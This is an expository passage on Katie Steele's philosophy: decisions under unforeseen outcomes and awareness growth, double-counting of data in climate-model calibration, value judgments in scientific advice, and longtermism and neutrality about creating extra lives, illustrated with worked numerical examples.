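Suppose a policymaker has a credence of 0.9 that one of the foreseen outcomes of a technology will occur, and a credence of 0.1 in the catch-all, which covers the unforeseen outcomes. Suppose also that, on average, the technology would be 10 units better than doing without it if a foreseen outcome occurs, and 150 units worse if an unforeseen one does. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so the policymaker should refuse it. This caution requires no special precautionary rule. Conversely,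 if a policymaker with these credences refuses the technology, they must expect the unforeseen outcomes to make it more than 90 units worse on average.

The decision depends heavily on the figure of 150. If it were 50, the technology would be worth 4 and the policymaker should go ahead. Steele and Stefánsson suggest basing such estimates on how similar ventures have turned out, which is sensible, but nothing very similar to planetary cooling has happened before. Working backwards also fails if the policymaker suspects that *every* foreseen outcome leaves out something important, because there is then no fully described outcome to compare against.

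### Awareness Reflection

The book's strongest positive claim is Awareness Reflection, a principle for people who expect their awareness to grow. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach has a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud, and 0.2 in some other kind of weather that they cannot bring to mind. Under Awareness Reflection, if they expect to become more aware and expect nothing else about them to change, their credence in sun now should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they expect to be less confident of sun once they remember the missing weather, they should be less confident already, because their later self will know everything they know now and more.

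The more exact version is P(A | P+) = P+(A). Your credence in A, on the supposition that your more aware credences will be P+, should equal the credence that P+ assigns to A. Steele and Stefánsson support this with a betting argument adapted from one Bas van Fraassen gave in 1984 for ordinary learning.

Let Q be the proposition "once I remember the missing weather, my credence in sun will be 0.4". Suppose the beachgoer has a credence of 0.5 in Q but, supposing that Q is true, a credence of 0.6 in sun. The principle says this should be 0.4. A bookmaker now sells the beachgoer three bets, each at a price the beachgoer considers fair:

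- Bet 1 costs $30 and pays $100 if Q is true and it is sunny.
- Bet 2 costs $30 and pays $60 if Q is false.
- Bet 3 costs $10 and pays $20 if Q is true.

If Q is false, the beachgoer has paid $70 and gets back $60. If Q is true, they collect $20 from bet 3 and still hold bet 1, which now pays $100 if it is sunny. Their credence in sun is now 0.4, so they are willing to sell the bookmaker a matching bet for $40. The two bets on sun cancel out, and the beachgoer has again paid $70 and received $60. They therefore lose $10 whatever happens.

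Steele and Stefánsson argue that the beachgoer can plan for a discovery without being able to describe it, and only has to predict how it might affect their credences in sun and cloud. But the argument does require the beachgoer to have a credence in Q, and many people who expect surprises have no such precise expectations about themselves. The principle also does not apply if the person expects to be drugged or otherwise changed in a way that would make their later self less trustworthy.

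In another talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson described the constraints on people who anticipate awareness growth as "surprisingly strict", but they still leave a lot of freedom. For example, the beachgoer might think it equally likely that they will end up with credences of 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or the reverse. The average is 0.4 for each, so they satisfy Awareness Reflection. But they are certain to violate Reverse Bayesianism, because the ratio of their credences in sun and cloud will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3.

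Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. Suppose someone prefers going to the beach now, but predicts that they will prefer to stay at home once they remember a kind of weather they have overlooked. They would pay to avoid changing their mind. Unlike Ulysses, who had a good reason to restrain his later self because the sirens would have distorted his preferences, the beachgoer would be paying to act on less information.

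### Critics and later work

Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends the catch-all that Steele and Stefánsson leave out of their general model. De Canson imagines someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. On de Canson's view, this person's possibilities already include a region that is neither novel nor poems, and hearing about short stories lets them make distinctions within it. All awareness growth is then refinement, which standard Bayesianism can handle.

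Many philosophers object that nobody could have a good reason to give the catch-all one credence rather than another. De Canson argues that this does not justify abandoning standard Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson could hardly press the objection, since their policymaker gives a credence to the unforeseen effects of cooling the planet. They instead question whether people can understand "everything else" and whether everyone has it in mind. In the book, they reply to an earlier draft of de Canson's paper, granting that it may be admirable to leave room for the unknown, but they want a model that also fits people who do not. They also say that a universal catch-all suits some other purposes, so the disagreement is partly about the model's purpose.

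Reverse Bayesianism still has defenders. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides awareness growth into two stages. People first revise what they take the possibilities to be, then extend their credences to the new ones. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule like Reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right about the coin, where the person has to stop treating "tails" and "lion" as the same thing. Whether such a theory helps with the physicist is less clear, because special relativity favours a constant speed of light even after the physicist has correctly identified the possibilities.

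Some economists have loosened Reverse Bayesianism. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities that the person used to take seriously. Schipper (2025) imagines a person who has several candidate credence functions and acts on the one they trust most. When they become aware of something new, they update each candidate by Reverse Bayesianism and also update their trust in each. They may then trust a different candidate most, in which case they seem to an observer to have broken the rule. This approach keeps the rule for each candidate, but it agrees with Steele and Stefánsson that the credences a rational person acts on need not keep their old ratios.

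### Life-changing choices

Schipper suggests that this kind of updating may suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or gaining sight after being blind. Nobody can know what such experiences are like until they have them, so Paul argues that people cannot choose them rationally by considering how good they would be.

In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) agree that transformative experiences radically change people's knowledge, and they explain this change as awareness growth. A prospective parent is unsure which experiences parenthood will bring and also doesn't know all the possibilities. They may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function reasonably well, which would be an expansion. Or they may find that how much they enjoy company now depends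 on how sociable their child is, which would be a refinement.

Steele and Stefánsson disagree with Paul that this makes a rational choice impossible. They advise the prospective parent to ask how someone with the same beliefs and preferences, but greater awareness, would value the unforeseen part of parenthood. If the prospective parent thinks there is a 60% chance that this person would value it at 50 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −20, the prospective parent should value it at 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 22. Prospective parents can base these guesses on people like themselves who already have children, and on how their own earlier big decisions turned out. Paul suggests that people could instead choose based on how much they value discovering what the experience is like. Steele and Stefánsson consider this a last resort, because it reduces everything unforeseen about parenthood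 to the person's attitude to surprise.

Parenthood can also change what a person cares about. A parent who says it was worth it may have learned something, or may just have acquired new values. Steele and Stefánsson say that people should defer to possible future selves only if those selves are more enlightened, not merely different. They give no clear test for the difference, and their argument against Reverse Bayesianism makes one harder to find. If there is no general rule for how credences should change as awareness grows, people cannot tell from the size or direction of a change whether it is an improvement.

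## Climate evidence, scientific advice and future people

### Using the same data twice

Climate models contain quantities that scientists cannot yet work out from physics. One is the aerosol forcing, which measures how much small particles from industry and other human sources alter the Earth's energy balance. Scientists often set such quantities by calibration, also called tuning, which means choosing the values that make the model's output fit observations. Many think the same observations cannot then count as evidence for the model. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl 2016) quotes a passage in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, took this view: "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation".

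In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that Bayesians should reject this rule. Suppose two models are equally credible, and each has one parameter with two equally credible values. The likelihood of each version of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data.

| Version | Credence before | Likelihood | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first value | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
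| Model 1, second value | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 2, first value | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model 2, second value | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each final credence is the earlier credence times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all four versions. The credence in Model 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Given Model 1, the credence in its first parameter value rises from 0.5 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A single update has therefore calibrated Model 1 and confirmed it against Model 2. The mistake would be to update on the same data again, which would raise the credence in Model 1 to about 0.88 without any new evidence.

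Credence in Model 1 rises because its average likelihood is 0.35, against 0.15 for Model 2. The average includes the parameter values that fit badly, so having one value that fits well helps a model only to a limited extent. A model can also gain because its best-fitting value was more plausible to begin with. Suppose each model has one parameter value with a likelihood of 0.6 and another with a likelihood of 0.1, but the value that fits well has a prior credence of 0.8 within Model 1 and only 0.2 within Model 2. The averages are then 0.5 and 0.2, and credence in Model 1 rises to about 0.71.

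Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that include only human influences on the climate with models that also include natural ones. They used about 250 years of temperature records to estimate the aerosol forcing and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, and their aerosol forcings lay in the weaker half of the initial range. The same records had therefore narrowed the range for aerosol forcing and favoured the models with natural influences.

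The philosopher John Worrall defends the rule against double-counting. He grants that data used to set a parameter support the resulting version of a theory over its other versions, but he denies that they support the theory itself. The example of Ptolemy's astronomy seems to support his view. The planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers refined Ptolemy's theory to fit these observations, whereas the apparent backward motion follows from the basic geometry of Copernicus's theory. Most people would say the observations support Copernicus's theory more.

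In *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), Steele and Werndl show that Worrall's rule holds in some special cases. For example, two models might make exact predictions, *z* = *ax* + *by* + *c* and *z* = *dx* + *ey*² + *f*, with all their parameter settings equally credible. Suppose *z* is 6, 8 and 12 when (*x*, *y*) is (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4). These three observations fix the parameters of both models and favour neither. In a fourth observation, *z* is 10 at (3, 4). The first model predicts exactly 10 and the second about 11.1, so only the fourth observation separates them. But most scientific models allow for random error, so no observation eliminates every setting but one, and calibration never finishes.

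Gerhard Schurz reads Worrall more charitably, taking the rule to cover only theories that scientists could have fitted equally well to any possible data. A Bayesian can accept the rule in this form, since such a theory gives the actual data no higher a likelihood than it would have given any other data.

Steele and Werndl also look at statistical methods that don't use credences in hypotheses. One of these, classical hypothesis testing, also permits double-counting. In a 2007 study, for example, Stone and colleagues used temperatures from 1940 to 2005 to estimate the effects of greenhouse gases, sulphate emissions, volcanoes and the sun. The estimates for the first three differed significantly from zero. Based on the same data, Stone and colleagues preferred a model with those three influences to the 15 other combinations.

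In cross-validation, the analyst tests a model on data not used to fit it. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the missing one, then repeats this for every observation. In an example with six observations, Steele and Werndl find that a model with two variables has an average error of 19.0, while a simpler model with one variable has an average error of 13.8. The simpler model is selected, although the other fits the full set better. The analyst then uses all six observations to set the selected model's parameters, so each observation is used for both testing and calibration.

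The Akaike information criterion, another common method, penalises models for having more parameters, and lower scores are better. In the same example, the two models score almost equally on fit, 3.64 for the larger and 3.65 for the smaller, but the penalties are 1.50 and 0.67. The smaller model therefore has the better total, 4.31 compared with 5.14. Models tend to look better on data they have already been fitted to, and the penalty corrects for this, so the IPCC's worry has some basis. But neither method requires scientists to reserve some data for calibration and the rest for confirmation.

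Steele and Werndl concede that scientists are right to distrust ad hoc tuning, where an implausible adjustment compensates for another fault in the model. They also accept that past data may provide little evidence of how well a model will predict a warmer future. Mathias Frisch's *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) describes conditions under which successful prediction confirms a model more than fitting does. This is compatible with Steele and Werndl's main claim, which is only that data used to fit a model can also provide some support for it.

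A harder problem is that all the available models may be wrong. Suppose scientists reserve a credence of 0.2 for models nobody has built, and give the two models in the table 0.4 each. If the unknown models would together give the data a likelihood of 0.9, the credence in Model 1 falls to about 0.37, even though the data still favour it over Model 2. Nobody knows what that likelihood is, so scientists can compare the two models much more securely than they can judge whether the better one is good enough to rely on.

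### What scientists tell policymakers

Scientists who have formed credences must still decide how to report them. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this involves value judgments, because the evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others.

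Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion. Advisers usually have to translate their credences into coarser terms. IPCC authors, for example, use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Scientists advising a coastal town might have a credence between 0.85 and 0.95 that the sea will flood it by 2060. "Very likely" may exaggerate the danger, and "likely" may lead the council to assume a probability of about 70%. If an unnecessary sea wall would waste a modest amount of money and an unexpected flood would kill people, exaggeration is the less serious mistake. Whichever term they choose, the scientists are judging, perhaps without noticing, which mistake matters more.

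Rudner had also argued that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept that it is the right one. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence of 0.9 does not involve accepting anything. Steele strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist may simply have a credence, but announcing it to policymakers is an act with consequences.

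Gregor Betz defends value-free advice in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He thinks that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and that experts who let their own values shape their findings take over part of that role. He proposes that scientists hedge their findings until what they report is beyond reasonable doubt. The town's advisers could say that the probability of a flood is at least 66%, or give the whole range from 85% to 95%. Neither statement requires them to weigh the risk of building an unneeded wall against the risk of losing lives.

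Betz's argument is stronger when the advisers can write what they like and the council knows how to use a range. Steele's is stronger when a report allows only a few fixed terms, or when the audience will round the answer off anyway. Hedging also has consequences, since a council that hears only "at least 66%" may build too low a wall. Betz could reply that the scientists have still told the truth and that the council is responsible for what it does with it. But the scientists chose which true statement to make, and if they foresaw how the council would understand it, it is hard to see how they could choose well without considering the effects.

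"Making Climate Decisions" (2015), by Steele and Richard Bradley, deals with the council's side of the problem. They classify the kinds of uncertainty that a person or organisation faces when framing a climate decision, and the strategies for choosing despite them. They aim to make the treatment of uncertainty more transparent. This would also help with the problem of advice, because a council that can see where the analysis relies on a judgment can substitute its own.

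### Longtermism and extra lives

Longtermists hold that even very distant consequences must count in moral assessment and decisions. In *'Longtermism'*, Steele (2022) asks whether it is better to help a billion people today for certain or to take a 1% chance of helping a trillion people in the future. The second option helps 10 billion people in expectation, ten times as many as the first, but to many people it looks like gambling with lives.

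The stakes are highest for human extinction, which could prevent trillions of people from ever existing. How bad that would be depends partly on whether extra good lives make the world better, as totalists believe. A well-known objection to totalism is that it implies the "repugnant conclusion". On this view, a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, would be better than 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, because total welfare would be 1,000 billion rather than 800 billion.

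In 2021 Steele joined 28 other philosophers and economists, including Stefánsson, Broome and the longtermist William MacAskill, in a statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that an ethical theory may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research on population ethics. They did not agree on which theory is right. Anyone who accepts the statement cannot refute a totalist case for longtermism just by showing that it implies the repugnant conclusion.

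The philosopher Kieran Setiya rejects that case because of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. In *Boston Review* in 2022, he wrote that "the extra lives don't make the world a better place, all by themselves". He accepts that people should probably do more to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. But he thinks that small risks of extinction should not outweigh everything else, and that how well people's lives go matters rather than how many people there are.

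Steele answered him in a September 2022 seminar in Stockholm. Her argument later became "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In a 2023 working-paper version, Steele points out that some of the threats longtermists worry about would not change the number of people. A tyranny that lasted thousands of years would make a vast number of lives worse, and neutrality gives no reason to ignore that.

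### Why neutrality is "greedy"

Steele's reply about extinction builds on an argument by John Broome. The handout for the seminar, *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022), illustrates it with an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz. Each number is one person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists:

- D = (3, 4, –)
- E = (3, 4, 1)
- F = (3, 3, 3)

E is the same as D except for an extra person with a good life, so neutrality implies that neither is better. But they cannot be equally good. If they were, D would also be as good as (3, 4, 2), so (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 2) would be equally good, even though the third person is better off in (3, 4, 2). Broome concludes that D and E are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

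F is plausibly better than E, because it has more total welfare, distributed more equally. F therefore cannot be worse than D. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, which contradicts neutrality. Yet the second person is worse off in F than in D. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because the extra life has offset that person's loss.

The losses can be much larger. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 8, and 90 more people could exist with a welfare of 0.1 each. By neutrality, adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. The average welfare of the hundred would be 0.89. A world where all hundred had a welfare of 1 would be better, on the rule Steele uses to compare populations of equal size, because its average is higher. By the same reasoning as before, that world cannot be worse than the original, even though the original ten people each fall from 8 to 1.

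Neutrality therefore gives no welfare-based reason *against* large sacrifices by present people for the sake of more future lives. Steele concludes that it does not protect the present from longtermism as Setiya hoped, but she also says that it gives no reason *for* such sacrifices. Setiya can still use neutrality to reject many longtermists' claim that people have strong reasons to reduce the risk of extinction, if the extra lives are all that is at stake. However, Setiya cannot use it to show that present people's interests come first when they conflict with the creation of more people.

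### When gains disappear too

Extra lives can also offset gains. Let G = (3, 3, –). F is G with one more good life, so F is not better than G. F is better than E, so E cannot be better than G either, even though E makes the second person better off than in G and adds another person with a good life.

Steele uses this against Setiya's own example. Setiya ranks world peace above the death of 99% of humanity, and that above extinction, and says that many people would see the larger gap between the first two. Neutrality does remove the large gap between the last two. But Steele argues that it plausibly makes world peace and extinction incommensurable as well, even though peace would be much better for everyone alive and the people born later would have excellent lives. In the handout, Steele calls this arguably the most disturbing side of neutrality.

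A defender could say that moderately good lives are neutral but excellent ones make the world better. Rabinowicz distinguishes this "moderate" version from the "radical" one, on which every good life is neutral. The moderate version could explain why peace is better than extinction, but it would also imply that losing trillions of excellent future lives would be very bad, which is the conclusion Setiya wanted to avoid.

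Broome thinks greediness destroys the appeal of neutrality. Climate change will probably alter how many people are born, and if such changes are neutral, he fears that combining them with the harm will make the overall effect of global warming "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele thinks Broome reaches this result by assuming that a future person's welfare cannot be compared with that of a different person who might have existed instead. A believer in neutrality can drop that assumption. If one policy leads to Alice's birth and another to the birth of a happier person, Bob, the second policy can then be better even though neither person would exist under both. But this answers Broome only where the number of people stays the same, whereas his worry was about changes in that number.

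Rabinowicz and Johann Frick are less troubled by greediness. Frick also allows the ranking of two options to depend on what else is available. E may be as acceptable as D when they are the only options, but not when F is also available, because choosing E would then create needless inequality. This breaks the chain of comparisons that leads from D to F. Steele tentatively suggests that this approach would not help critics of longtermism much, because under the worked-out theories of this kind, the lives of additional people can still affect which option is best.

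### Disputing the facts

Steele compares longtermism to Peter Singer's argument about global poverty. Singer says that anyone who could save a child from drowning in a pond with little sacrifice ought to do so, and that people in rich countries are in a similar position to help the distant poor. A sensible critic would accept that the child should be saved but might ask whether donations really save lives so cheaply. Steele thinks critics of longtermism should likewise challenge whether its maxims apply to real choices, "not their intuitive plausibility", as she puts it in her abstract for the seminar. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also thinks critics would do better to rely on the facts than on moral theory.

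Critics cannot make their case just by showing that the chance of success is small. If the chance of helping a trillion people were 0.05% instead of 1%, the expected number helped would be 500 million, and helping a billion people today would be better. But a longtermist could reply that there may be a thousand trillion future people, in which case a one-in-a-million chance of helping them would match the billion.

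Critics do better to ask whether a project would reduce the risk at all, and whether the alternatives help only people alive now. Steele finds it quite plausible that strengthening shared institutions would prepare the world for future threats better than projects aimed at particular disasters, partly because the threats may be unexpected. If spending on institutions lowered the risk of extinction as much as a project aimed at engineered viruses, both would benefit future people equally, however many there might be. The benefits to people alive now could then decide which to fund.
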